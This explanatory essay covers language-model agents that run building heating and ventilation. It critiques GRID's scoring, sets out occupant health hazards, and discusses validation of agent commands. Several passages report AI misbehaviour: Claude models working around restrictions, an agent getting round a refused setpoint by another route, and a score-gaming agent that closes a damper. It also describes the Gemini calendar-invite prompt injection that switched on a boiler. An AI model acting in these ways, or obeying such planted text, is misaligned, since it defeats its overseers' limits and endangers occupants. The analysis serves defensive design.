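The heater's own electricity use can also make Temperature → Energy pass when the room hasn't warmed. With the windows wide open on a cold day, the room might not warm, but the heater would still draw 1,000 watts and raise the energy reading. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* calls an intervention *direct* only if all its effects run through the variable it targets. One of its counterexamples is a medical treatment with a placebo effect, where deciding to treat affects recovery by a route other than the drug.

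Researchers call such actions *off-target* or *fat-hand* interventions. *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (Choo, Shiragur and Uhler, 2024) models each action as affecting a random set of variables. Its algorithms require the probability that each action affects only one of two variables joined by a causal arrow, and a record afterwards of which variables the action affected. In gene editing, the target gene's sequence helps predict off-target effects. These effects are easier to predict for a heater, because its label gives its power and the wiring shows what else is on the circuit.

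*Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) shows that, with enough data, researchers can learn just as much about the graph without knowing which variables each experiment targeted, provided they also have readings from the undisturbed system. But *CITRIS* (2022), on learning causal variables from sequences of observations, shows that two variables cannot in general be told apart if every intervention changes them together. In GRID's office, the heater's warmth and its electricity use always occurred together. Some trials that warmed the room another way, such as with air from a heated corridor, would separate them.

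A simpler remedy is to add the relay to the graph as a separate variable. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* treats the experimenter's action as a variable, and so do Gamella and colleagues, whose graph has arrows from each fan's load to its speed, the current it draws and the air pressure. For the office, the arrows would be Heater relay → Temperature, Heater relay → Energy and Temperature → Humidity. An experimenter could then subtract the heater's energy use from the total and test whether a warmer room makes the other equipment use more energy, which is usually what a building manager wants to know.

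### The scores in six settings

Researchers usually grade a learned graph by three numbers. *Precision* is the share of proposed arrows that are right, and *recall* is the share of true arrows found. The third, F1, combines the two. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) gives it as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the true arrows found, FP the false arrows proposed and FN the true arrows missed. A perfect graph scores 1.

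Ehsan and colleagues compared GRID with ten other methods. The table also includes their version of GRID that sends no commands. The arrow counts are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Setting | Arrows: right / proposed / true | GRID | GRID without commands | PC alone | Language model alone | Best of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated room | 6 / 6 / 6 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.75 (IID) |
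| With noisy sensors | 6 / 8 / 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.80 (JCI) |
| With hidden influences | 6 / 6 / 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.77 (NOTEARS) |
| ASHRAE contest data | 4 / 4 / 5 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 (ICP) |
| Real office | 8 / 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 (GIES, IID) |
| Five simulated zones | 12 / 15 / 22 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.58 (JCI, ABCD) |

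GRID ranked first in every setting, but with noisy sensors it scored 0.86 both with and without the commands. That result is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that interventions are "crucial under noise and confounding".

GRID's perfect score in the simulated room is less impressive than it looks. The true graph there has an arrow from every input to every outcome, and GRID's rules forbid arrows that leave an outcome. Those rules allow arrows between only nine pairs of variables, and six of those pairs are connected in the true graph. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) recommends comparing a learned graph with a random one that has the same number of arrows. Six arrows drawn at random under GRID's rules would on average include four true ones and score 0.67, higher than nine of the ten baselines. The GRID paper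 does not say whether the baselines were given the same rules. The best baseline, IID, apparently connected every pair of variables.

The true graph may also misrepresent the simulator. Ehsan and colleagues write that the simulator lowers satisfaction when energy use is excessive, so energy affects satisfaction there. The graph has no arrow from energy to satisfaction, so a method that found this effect would score lower.

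In the office, most of the correct arrows were built into the measurements. Software calculated satisfaction from temperature, humidity and air quality, which guarantees an arrow from each to satisfaction. Energy consumption was the total from the smart plugs that powered the heater, humidifier and fan, so operating any of them changed it, which accounts for three more arrows. The remaining two are probably the links from temperature to humidity and from humidity to air quality, which the paper gives as examples in its extended graph. PC and the language model each found six of the eight arrows without sending a command. The office test shows that GRID can run real devices and process their readings, but it is weak evidence that GRID can discover anything unknown about a room.

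The ASHRAE setting had no interventions. Its variables include outdoor temperature and year of construction, which nobody can change by command. A Random Forest, a statistical model trained on the existing data, predicted what would have happened if these variables had been different. The model reproduces the correlations it learned, so its predictions cannot separate cause from coincidence as a real experiment can.

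GRID relearns its graph after each round and stops when the graph matches the truth, which could also raise its scores. Suppose a method had a 5% chance of finding the true graph in each round. If it could stop at the first match, it would succeed 95% of the time within the 60 rounds allowed in the simulations and 54% of the time within the 15 allowed in the office. GRID's rounds build on each other, so these figures only illustrate the advantage. Liu and colleagues rule out this advantage in their benchmark by hiding the true graph from the agent, which has to decide when to submit an answer.

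### How much the commands contributed

Ehsan and colleagues ran an ablation study in the five-zone simulation, removing parts of GRID to see what each contributes. The full system scored 0.650. It scored 0.622 without the edge ranking, 0.533 without the language model's interventions, and 0.424 without the updates to the data set. Without both the interventions and the updates, it scored 0.634, almost as high as the full system.

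The full system proposed 15 arrows and got 12 right, while the version without interventions or updates proposed 19 and got 13 right. The commands therefore removed three false arrows and one true one. That may be worthwhile, but it is a small gain for a procedure that operates heaters.

It is also odd that removing either part alone lowered the score much more than removing both. GRID without commands, which should be nearly the same system, scored only 0.43 in the main comparison. The language model's answers vary between runs, and the paper gives one figure for each version with no measure of spread, so the differences may be partly chance. Running each version twenty times would show whether they are.

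### What the cost and risk scores count

The abstract of the GRID paper states that its experiments have "low operational impact in most scenarios", with a cost of at most 0.026. A reader might take this to mean that the commands were safe for the room and the people in it. The formula measures something else. For each intervention i, Ehsan and colleagues calculate the fractional loss of satisfaction, si, and the fractional increase in energy use, εi, counting any improvement as zero. The cost of an arrow e is the average over the interventions that tested it:

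cost(e) = average of (0.6 · si + 0.6 · εi)

A method's cost is the average of cost(e) over the false arrows in its final graph, and is defined as zero if there are none.

GRID's precision was 1.00 in the simulated room, the version with hidden influences, the ASHRAE data and the office. It reports zero cost and zero risk in those four settings and no others. The zeros restate the precision score and don't measure what the commands did.

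Suppose a heating test halves satisfaction and doubles energy use. The formula gives it a cost of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.9. But the test adds nothing to GRID's cost, because Temperature → Satisfaction is a true arrow. A test of an arrow that GRID later discards also adds nothing, however unpleasant the test was. Since a sharp fall in satisfaction is good evidence that the arrow is real, the most disruptive tests are among the most likely to be left out.

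Averaging also hides harm. A method with one false arrow that carries a penalty of 0.3 scores 0.3, but if it adds two false arrows that carry no penalty, its score improves to 0.1. The formula also records no energy increase if the earlier reading was zero, so it would not count the energy used by turning on the first device in an idle room.

The paper gives no formula for risk. In its main comparison, risk is about 93% of cost for six of the seven baselines in each of the three single-room simulations, and 80% of cost for all seven in the office. Risk there seems to be little more than cost multiplied by a constant. GRID's risk with noisy sensors was 0.036, in a simulation that allowed temperatures up to 40 °C.

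The ablation table appears to use the same names for a different measure. In every row except the full system's, cost equals one minus precision, and risk equals cost squared. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) defines precision as one minus the *false discovery rate*, the share of proposed arrows that are wrong, so "cost" in those rows is the false discovery rate.

| Version of GRID | Precision | Printed cost | 1 − precision | Printed risk | (1 − precision)² |
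|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as the only source of arrows | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| No interventions or updates | 0.684 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| No edge ranking | 0.609 | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Full system | 0.800 | 0.026 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.040 |

The full system's figures match those in the main comparison, so they were probably copied from there. The formula that fits all the other rows would give it a cost of 0.200 and a risk of 0.040. Its cost would still be the lowest in the table, but tied with that of a version with the same precision, and the nearly eightfold advantage would disappear.

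### Measuring physical risk

A measure of physical risk would start from the command log and cover every command, whether the arrow it tested proved true, false or undecided. For each one it would record the highest and lowest temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide level that followed, how long each stayed outside its limits, and whether anyone was in the room. A common way to combine the size and duration of overheating is in degree-hours:

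D = ∫ max(0, T(t) − Tmax) dt

The room in the earlier heating example starts at 22 °C, with a 1,000-watt heater and a limit of 30 °C. If the heater stays on for eight hours, the room spends about 5 hours and 35 minutes above the limit, peaks just below 32 °C and accumulates about 8 degree-hours. GRID's cost for the same test would be zero if the arrow were true.

The log should have separate entries for the equipment, including the number of starts, the peak electrical load and any safety cut-outs that tripped. Ehsan and colleagues capped the office test at 1,000 interventions a day, but the five-minute minimum gap between interventions already limited it to 288, so the cap could never take effect. The log should also show commands that failed or that a safety check blocked, and how long each device stayed on after the program lost contact with it. The worst case should be reported alongside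 the average, because averaging would hide one night with the heater stuck on among a hundred harmless fan tests.

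## How a wrong command arises and what it does in an occupied building

A heater stuck on overnight wastes some electricity in an empty office, but in a bedroom it can do real harm to a sleeping baby or someone too ill to get up, since neither can open a window or unplug the heater. An engineer checking a command log for dangerous commands therefore needs to know which limits apply to the people in the room, and for some hazards health bodies have not set a firm limit.

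### Cold and heat

The World Health Organization's *Housing and Health Guidelines* (WHO, 2018) give 18 °C as a safe minimum indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons. Cold air inflames the lungs, and cold narrows the blood vessels, which strains the heart. In a British study that followed people over time, blood pressure fell by 0.5 mmHg for each extra degree of room temperature. In a Scottish study, people in homes below 16 °C had nearly five times the odds of high blood pressure. WHO rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate and does not claim that harm begins at exactly 18 °C. It says older people, children and people with chronic illnesses, especially of the heart and lungs, may need a higher minimum.

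How soon a house gets that cold after someone turns off the heating depends on its time constant τ:

T(t) = Tout + (Tstart − Tout) · e^(−t/τ)

A house at 21 °C with a time constant of 40 hours would cool to WHO's minimum of 18 °C in about six hours if the heating were off and it were 0 °C outside, ignoring warmth from people and appliances. If an agent turned off the heating by mistake at 22:00, the house would fall below that minimum at around four in the morning, when nobody is likely to notice.

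WHO has no equivalent maximum. An earlier WHO working group found no demonstrable risk to healthy, sedentary people between 18 and 24 °C. When WHO looked for evidence on homes above 24 °C, it found six studies that had measured indoor temperature, but none gave direct evidence on deaths, heatstroke or hospital admissions. There is some evidence of milder harm. Among 113 older people in the Netherlands, each additional degree indoors between 20.8 and 29.3 °C raised the risk of disturbed sleep by 24%. People also adapt to the heat of their local climate. The outdoor temperature at which deaths are lowest averages 23.3 °C in northern continental cities and 29.4 °C in Mediterranean ones.

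The body cools itself mainly by evaporating sweat, and humid air slows evaporation. A room at 30 °C is therefore more dangerous with a humidifier running, but an agent that checks temperature and humidity separately could accept both the heating and the humidifier commands. Children, older people and those with heart, lung or psychiatric illness cope least well with heat. Britain's National Health Service recommends 16–20 °C for a room where a baby sleeps, because overheating raises the risk of sudden infant death, but WHO says children may need more than 18 °C.

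GRID's declared range of 18–30 °C seems permissive compared with these figures. Its lower limit is WHO's minimum for the general population, which leaves no margin for frail people, and its upper limit is six degrees above the top of the range that WHO's working group considered free of demonstrable risk.

### Damp, mould and dirty humidifiers

Lowering a room's temperature also raises its relative humidity. If an agent lets a spare bedroom fall from 21 to 14 °C to save energy, and the amount of water vapour stays the same, the relative humidity rises from 50% to about 78%, and higher still next to a cold outside wall. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advises keeping indoor humidity below 60%, ideally between 30% and 50%. GRID's upper limit is 70%.

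Too little ventilation also causes damp and mould. Cooking, washing and breathing add water vapour to the air, and WHO warns that without enough airflow it builds up and lets mould and bacteria grow. The warning is about insulation that seals a house too tightly, but a closed damper or a stopped fan also traps moisture. Damp and mould are associated with asthma, respiratory infections and allergic lung disease. According to the EPA, wet materials usually stay free of mould if they dry within 24 to 48 hours, so one night of overhumidifying matters much less than two weeks of it.

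A humidifier can also spread bacteria while the humidity reading is on target. Microbes grow in standing water, and an ultrasonic humidifier releases them into the air in fine droplets. The EPA advises owners of portable humidifiers to change the water daily and clean the tank every third day. An agent with a smart plug can start a humidifier that has stood half full for a month, and neither its temperature sensor nor its humidity sensor would detect the problem. Inhaled droplets can carry *Legionella*, which causes a severe form of pneumonia. It grows best in water between about 25 and 45 °C, so a heating experiment that keeps a room at 28 °C can warm the tank water into that range.

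### Stale air and flue gas

A classroom gets stuffy much faster than it gets cold. The carbon dioxide concentration C in a room follows

V · dC/dt = G − Q · (C − Cout)

where V is the volume of the room, G is the rate at which people breathe out carbon dioxide, Q is the flow of outdoor air and Cout is the concentration outdoors. ASHRAE's ventilation standard requires 5 litres of outdoor air per second for each person in a classroom for older pupils, plus 0.6 for each square metre of floor. With 25 people in a room of 70 square metres and 200 cubic metres, that makes 167 litres per second. If each person breathes out 0.005 litres of carbon dioxide per second, the concentration settles at about 1,170 parts per million (ppm).

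If an agent stops the fan and no other fresh air gets in, the carbon dioxide concentration in the classroom rises by 37.5 ppm a minute. In nine minutes it passes 1,500 ppm, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats readings consistently above that level as a sign of poor ventilation. After an hour and three quarters it passes 5,000 ppm, the US limit for an eight-hour working day. Classrooms leak air, so the actual rise would be slower. At 1,500 ppm, carbon dioxide is mainly a sign of how much of the room's air other people have already breathed, and that air may carry their viruses. A ten-minute test with the fan off would therefore do little harm, but leaving it off all morning in flu season might be harmful.

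Extracting too much air from a building can be more dangerous than extracting too little. A gas water heater or an open fireplace relies on its hot exhaust rising up the chimney. This draught is weak, about 15 pascals for a five-metre chimney with gas at 100 °C and outdoor air at 10 °C. An exhaust fan lowers the pressure indoors, and in a well-sealed house a strong one can overcome the draught and pull flue gas into the room. The gas can kill people if it contains carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell.

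WHO's air-quality guideline for carbon monoxide is 100 milligrams per cubic metre (about 87 ppm) over 15 minutes and 10 milligrams per cubic metre (about 9 ppm) over eight hours. A household alarm that meets the American standard may take up to four hours to sound at 70 ppm, so it protects against acute poisoning but not against breaches of WHO's guideline. A building agent that receives only temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide readings would not detect the carbon monoxide. Appliances that draw their combustion air straight from outdoors mostly avoid this hazard, so anyone giving an agent control of exhaust fans should first check which kind the building has.

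### Pipes, compressors and portable heaters

The American Red Cross advises people who leave home in cold weather to keep the heating at 13 °C or higher so that the pipes do not freeze. The house in the earlier example would reach 13 °C after 19 hours without heating. Pipes in outside walls or an unheated loft can freeze well before the thermostat shows an unusual temperature. Ice blocking a pipe raises the water pressure between the blockage and a closed tap until the pipe splits. The flood often begins only when the ice thaws, perhaps days after the command that caused it.

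Rapid switching damages compressors. After a compressor stops, the pressures on its two sides need time to even out. If it restarts too soon, the motor has to push against high pressure, draws a heavy current and overheats. Frequent starts can also carry lubricating oil out of the compressor faster than it returns. Control programs commonly enforce a pause of three to five minutes before a restart. But a smart plug cuts power to the whole appliance, so the pause is enforced only if the manufacturer designed the appliance to begin the pause again when power returns.

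A portable heater can start a fire within minutes. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tells people to plug heaters directly into a wall socket, keep them about a metre from anything that burns, and not leave them running unattended or while asleep. Using a smart plug breaks the first instruction, and an agent that uses one to heat an empty room also breaks the last. A 1,500-watt heater on a 120-volt supply draws a continuous 12.5 amperes, and some smart plugs are rated for only 10. A person who walks over to switch on the heater would also see if somebody had pushed it against a sofa since its last use, but an agent reading a thermometer would not.

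Built-in protections catch some of these hazards.

| Hazard | Built-in protection | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheated room | High-limit cut-out in the heater | A heater that is itself too hot | A bedroom at 32 °C |
| Cold room | Freezestat | Near-freezing air at a water coil | A bedroom at 14 °C |
| Damp and mould | Humidistat on some humidifiers | Too much added moisture | Moisture trapped by poor ventilation |
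| Dirty humidifier | Low-water switch | An empty tank | Bacteria in a full one |
| Stale air | Usually none | Nothing | A fan that is off or a closed damper |
| Flue gas indoors | Spill switch on some gas appliances | Hot gas escaping at the appliance | Spillage from an appliance without the switch |
| Frozen pipes | Frost thermostat on some boilers | A cold boiler that still has power | Pipes in an outside wall, or a boiler switched off at the plug |
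| Damaged compressor | Restart delay, pressure and motor cut-outs | Most rapid switching | Repeated power cuts to a unit without a delay |
| Heater fire | Tip-over switch, thermal cut-out | A heater that falls over or overheats | A smart plug that overheats |

### Mistakes that pass for ordinary commands

An agent has to find the right point before it can command anything, which is hard on building networks. Neubauer and colleagues describe point names as cryptic and different for each vendor, with records that are often missing or inconsistent. Language models help to decode the names, but they are less accurate on complex equipment and unfamiliar naming schemes, so Neubauer and colleagues still want a person to check the result. Suppose Z14_SAT_SP sets the supply-air temperature and Z14_SPT_SP sets the room temperature (both names are invented). An agent that confused the two could set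 the room to 14 °C, which is routine for supply air but four degrees below WHO's minimum for a room.

An agent can write to the right point and still send the wrong number. Many controllers exchange data by Modbus, an old industrial protocol in which a register holds a whole number without a unit. The number 215 might mean 21.5 °C or 215 °F, depending on a table in a manual. A wrong direction is harder to spot than a wildly wrong value, because some valves close at 0% and others open. Designers often choose heating valves that open when they lose their signal, so that a fault leaves the building warm and its pipes unfrozen. An agent that sends 0 to such a valve to stop the heating may instead turn it on full, and a range check would not catch the error because 0 is a permitted value.

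A faulty sensor can mislead an agent that does everything else correctly. If a thermometer sticks at 19 °C and the target is 21 °C, the agent will keep calling for heat however warm the room gets. Carbon dioxide sensors can fail less obviously. Many cheap ones recalibrate themselves by assuming that the lowest reading of the past week or so was outdoor air, at about 400 ppm. This works in an office that empties at night. In a care home, where the true minimum may be 700 ppm, the sensor would then read about 300 ppm too low, and a stuffy room at 1,500 ppm would appear to be at an acceptable 1,200. GRID's BME680 estimates air quality from volatile gases and does not measure carbon dioxide directly.

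An agent with accurate sensor readings can still issue a bad command if it has a wrong model of how the equipment affects the air. For example, running a fan while the outdoor damper is closed only recirculates indoor air and brings in no fresh air, and opening the damper when there is wildfire smoke outside makes the indoor air worse. A causal graph learned from experiments can contain similar mistakes. If GRID discarded the arrow from temperature to humidity, a planner that relied on the graph would heat the room without predicting the drop in humidity.

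An agent's record of correct answers does not rule out such errors. In one study that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, extra training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at diagnosing faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100%, but the model could still give the wrong cause for a correct diagnosis, and it needed separate training for other kinds of equipment. In another, a team of agents gave different recommendations when the researchers ran it again. A technician who gets a correct diagnosis with a bad explanation can still fix the right machine, but an agent that acts on the explanation may change the wrong thing, and the command would look well reasoned in its log.

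### Goals and restrictions

Sometimes a harmful command helps an agent meet its goal. Suppose a designer scores an agent on energy use and room temperature but forgets air quality. In the classroom above, warming 167 litres of outdoor air per second from 0 to 21 °C takes about 4 kilowatts. Closing the outdoor damper saves that power without cooling the room, so the agent's score improves even though the pupils breathe staler air.

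Adding a penalty for carbon dioxide helps only if it outweighs the energy saved by closing the damper. At −20 °C, keeping the same damper open takes about 8 kilowatts, so a penalty that kept it open on a mild day may no longer do so. The air would then be worst on the coldest days, when people also keep the windows shut. A minimum airflow that the agent cannot lower avoids this problem. There is some evidence for the concern from simulation, where Shioda and colleagues found lower compliance with an office's carbon dioxide limit under GPT-5.

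A restriction works only if the agent cannot find another way to the same result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a tool's limits, with minimal real-world impact. Buildings offer many similar workarounds. An agent that may not set a bedroom above 24 °C might get the same heat by changing the schedule, marking the room as occupied, or switching on a heater at its plug, if it can write to those points. A complaint that the room is cold and a refused command would be enough to start it looking for alternatives, even without any wish to cause harm. Whoever writes the restriction therefore has to start from the highest temperature allowed for the occupants and identify every device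 that can heat the room beyond it.

### Instructions planted in ordinary data

In all these cases the agent was pursuing its owner's goal, but a stranger can also supply the goal. A language model receives instructions and data as text in the same prompt and does not reliably distinguish between them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) defines *indirect prompt injection* as malicious instructions hidden in outside material, such as emails, documents or calendar invitations, that the model reads while doing another task.

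Building agents read equipment manuals, work orders, operators' notes and complaints from occupants, and almost anyone in the building can write a complaint. Neubauer and colleagues found few designs that checked where this text came from or guarded against instructions in it. They recommend treating checks on the origin of inputs and on outputs as safety controls for any agent connected to a building.

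In August 2025 the Israeli security researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need* that text planted in a Google Calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant operate devices in an apartment. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that in the Tel Aviv apartment the lights went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up together, and a boiler switched on. The resident had only to ask Gemini for a summary of the calendar and then thank it. The attackers could switch on the boiler without direct access to it because the assistant that read the calendar could also use Google's home controls.

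Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini in all. Some controlled devices, while others revealed a user's location or email subjects. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. They reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defences before they published.

Google said that it had put several defences in place before the details came out. Gemini now asks the user to confirm potentially risky operations, including control of devices. Google also added classifiers that look for malicious instructions, and stricter handling of suspicious links. It tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although Nassi and colleagues had used them to switch on a boiler. No one else is known to have used them on a real victim. After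 the changes, the researchers lowered their estimate of the risk to between very low and medium.

Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but hard to defend against. Andy Wen, a security director at Google Workspace, expected the problem to "be with us for a while". He was right. In June 2026 SecurityWeek reported that the security firm SafeBreach, where Yair works, had found another way to plant instructions, through ordinary message notifications. SafeBreach had told Google about it in August 2025, and Google fixed it that November.

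Confirmation is probably the most useful of these defences for heating equipment, because it does not depend on recognising the attack. A resident who is reading a calendar and sees a request to start the boiler can refuse it. Confirmation is much less useful for an agent that adjusts a plant every few minutes through the night, when nobody is there to answer. Such an agent needs limits in fixed code, which apply whether a bad command comes from a planted instruction or a misread unit.

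### Two days without heat in Lviv

A cyberattack in Ukraine, which involved no language model, shows what false data in a heating system can do to residents. Late on 22 January 2024, attackers began sending Modbus commands to the heating controllers of a district energy company in Lviv that supplied heat to over 600 apartment buildings. Repairs took almost two days, while the temperature outside was below freezing. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a report for the security firm Dragos, gives the fullest account.

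The attackers made the controllers report wrong measurements rather than trying to destroy them, and the system then did the wrong thing by itself. A broken temperature sensor could have the same effect on a smaller scale. If it showed cold water as hot, an agent that relied on it would have no reason to add heat and might even reduce it.

The attackers also replaced the controllers' software with an older version that lacked the company's monitoring, so its staff could no longer see what the equipment was doing. A few thermometers in the apartments, connected to a separate system, would still have shown the homes getting cold. This is a good reason to give any agent, and its supervisors, at least one measurement that does not pass through the equipment the agent controls.

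Sources disagree about how many people the attack affected. Graham and colleagues write that it disrupted heating to over 600 apartment buildings. In The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*, a spokesperson for Ukraine's security service says that it affected more than 600 households and that the company quickly restored service. An apartment building can hold dozens of households, so the first figure may represent dozens of times as many households as the second. Neither source reports indoor temperatures or illness. The attack shows that false data can cut off heat for a large number of people in winter, but not how much this harms their health.

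The attackers may have entered through a router in April 2023, nine months before the attack. Because the company had not properly separated the parts of its network, they could send commands from their own machines directly to the heating controllers. Graham and colleagues counted more than 46,000 internet-exposed devices worldwide that communicated over Modbus. An agent on such a network could reach the same registers, and so could anyone who took control of the agent.

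### The incident record up to December 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a language-model agent's command to heating, humidity or ventilation equipment injuring someone or damaging a building. The nearest entry in the incident databases is the Gemini demonstration, which researchers staged and in which nobody was hurt. The AI Incident Database includes Wired's article about it, and the OECD's incident monitor lists it as *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025).

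This is weak evidence of safety, mainly because so few agents have run real equipment. Only four of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained use in daily operation. None let a model act without human oversight on tasks with direct safety implications, such as emergency ventilation or shutting down a boiler. If an agent ran a building for 100 nights without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 3% a night, at 95% confidence.

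Failures may also go unpublished. Neubauer and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in English, and they acknowledge that this may exclude failed deployments. Home users who connect an agent to a thermostat or smart plug do not publish papers about the results. Much of the likely harm would be hard to trace to a command. A burst pipe leaves a repair bill, but if a classroom is stuffy for a month and more pupils than usual catch colds, people will probably attribute the colds to the season.

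## Limits on what a single command may say

Fixed code can catch some wrong commands by checking their text before any device receives them. Suppose an agent is trying to warm a bedroom to 72 °F, but the thermostat there works in Celsius. The agent might output {"device": "bedroom_thermostat", "setpoint": 72, "unit": "F"} (the field names are invented). The code can check the format, whether the device exists, whether the agent has permission to use it, the unit, and the range, in that order, because it can't look up the range until it knows the device and the unit.

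### Five checks on one command

The code first compares the reply with a *schema*, a list of the fields a command must have and the type of content each may hold. A reply that breaks off halfway, or gives "warm" as the setpoint, fails this check. When Shioda and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b for their simulated office, 614 of 12,800 replies it wrote during training (4.8%) were invalid or cut short. Format checks can also miss bad values. Python's standard JSON parser accepts NaN, which means "not a number", as a number, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. Code that refuses setpoints below 18 or above 24 would therefore let NaN through. It would be stopped by code that accepts only setpoints between 18 and 24.

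Next, the code looks up "bedroom_thermostat" in its list of devices. The match should be exact, because code that accepted the nearest name could heat a different room. A second list holds the devices this agent may use, since some devices may exist but be off limits to it. In Joo and Kim's live runs, two commands named a setpoint that the plant does not let outside systems change. Of the 61 commands that reached the safety layer, 15 named a setpoint that the agent had no permission to change in that run. The agent was told its goal but not which setpoint it could use, and it got that information from the refusals. One night it tried to change the drying rotor's setpoint, was refused, and raised the permitted humidity setpoint ten seconds later.

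Such a list works only if every command must be checked against it. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a laboratory coating machine. The agent's commands take the same path as those from the operators' panels, so an interlock that stops an operator's command also stops the agent's.

The unit check converts 72 °F to 22.2 °C. Joo and Kim's tests suggest how much a missing unit can matter. They gave agents nine reading and diagnosis tasks based on the plant's records. Agents that saw only controller addresses and raw whole numbers avoided the most tempting misreading in about 6% of trials. Agents given names, units and quality flags avoided it in 60.5%.

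Finally, the code checks that 22.2 is within the bedroom's range, say 18–24 °C, and sends it to the thermostat. Some range checks involve two numbers. *ThermoLLM* allows each zone a heating setpoint of 12–23.25 °C and a cooling setpoint of 23.25–30 °C, and the heating setpoint must be the lower of the two. Because the ranges meet at 23.25 °C, this rule matters only if both setpoints are exactly 23.25. If the ranges overlapped, the rule would keep heating and cooling from working against each other.

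In these trials the range check caught less than the other checks. Shioda and colleagues collected 12,800 replies, and none of the valid ones needed clipping, although the prompt listed the ranges, which probably helped. Joo and Kim's safety layer refused 25 commands, 15 because they named a forbidden setpoint and ten because they broke limits on how far a setpoint may move, but none because a value was outside its permitted range. A range check is still worth having, because it takes almost no effort and a single missed value could be serious. But an agent that always passes it may still be choosing the wrong device or a bad value within the range.

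### Clip, refuse or hand over

If the model's reply has no unit field and the code reads 72 as degrees Celsius, the code can clip the value, refuse it, or hand control to a *fallback controller*, a conventional controller that takes over when the model fails.

Clipping a command of 72 sets the thermostat to 24 °C, the top of the range. The intended setting was 72 °F, or 22.2 °C, so the bedroom gets too warm. If the log keeps only the final value, the command looks like an ordinary request for a warm room. A wider range makes the error larger. With GRID's upper limit, the thermostat would be set to 30 °C. Clipping suits small excesses, such as a calculated valve opening of 103%. A value as far out of range as 72 usually means that something else about the command is wrong, in which case there is no reason to think the nearest permitted value is right.

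Adjusting a command without reporting the change can also mislead the model. Shioda and colleagues' simulator has a 40% minimum damper opening, so a model that changed its command from 10% to 35% would see no effect on the room and might then treat the damper as having no effect at any setting. ThermoLLM's program guards against this by giving the model both the setpoints it proposed and the ones the program applied.

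A refusal with a reason, such as "72 is above the limit of 24 °C", shows the model its mistake and records it in the log. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, built a control loop around such refusals. A checker lists the limits that a proposed action would break, a second step turns the list into a new prompt, and the model tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a cautious fallback policy or a human operator takes over. They tested the planning part on 180 randomly generated problems, in which the model had to find a permitted sequence of steps from a fault back to normal operation. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini found one every time within five reprompts. The problems were abstract networks of 4 to 25 states, so this is good evidence that a model can repair a plan when told which rule the plan broke, but not that the repaired plan would suit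 real equipment.

A refusal leaves the previous command in force, which isn't always safe. If a heater is running and the agent's "off" command is malformed, refusing it keeps the heater on. The reason given for a refusal also reveals the limit, so a model that is maximizing heat can request exactly 24 °C next time.

A fallback controller avoids the stuck heater because it issues its own command. In ThermoLLM, the fallback takes over after the first invalid reply, without a second request to the model. The model plans setpoints for five zones over the next 75 minutes, and the code checks the whole plan but uses only the first 15 minutes. One invalid setpoint for an hour from now can therefore put all five zones under the fallback rules. In simulation, the fallback acted in about 0.07% of decisions, or roughly once every two weeks.

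However, a smooth handover to the fallback can hide how much of the control the model is doing. Energy and comfort results for the whole system include the time when the fallback was in charge, so they mean little unless the researchers also report how often that happened. Neubauer and colleagues write that any language model that does more than advise needs code that enforces limits, built-in fallback controllers and independent checks on sensors, and that current prototypes have none of these. ThermoLLM, which appeared after the March 2026 cut-off of their review, has the first two. Whichever response a designer chooses, the log should record the value the model output, the value the device received, and the reason for any difference.

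### One digit, a mask or a menu

A designer can also reduce the possible errors by restricting the model's output. The narrowest useful output is a single digit, which researchers tried on a simulated oven with a target of 150 °C. They wrote the rule of an on/off thermostat in plain English: heat below 140 °C, stop above 160 °C, and in between repeat the last action. At each step, a language model on a desktop computer received the temperature and the last action and had to answer 0 or 1. If it answered anything else, the program prompted it again, and after a few failures an ordinary coded thermostat chose instead. In the main run, the model's choices matched the coded thermostat's at every step. Both switched the heater 20 times, and the fallback was never used.

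This run shows that a model can follow a rule that its prompt spells out completely, but a coded thermostat does the same job with less that can go wrong. The run is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because nothing failed. The retries would probably not have helped, since the program repeated the same prompt to a model set to give its most likely answer each time. The format check could not have caught an answer of 1 at 165 °C, which is valid but wrong. In another run, the researchers removed the instruction to repeat the last action, and the heater switched 58 times without any breach of the format.

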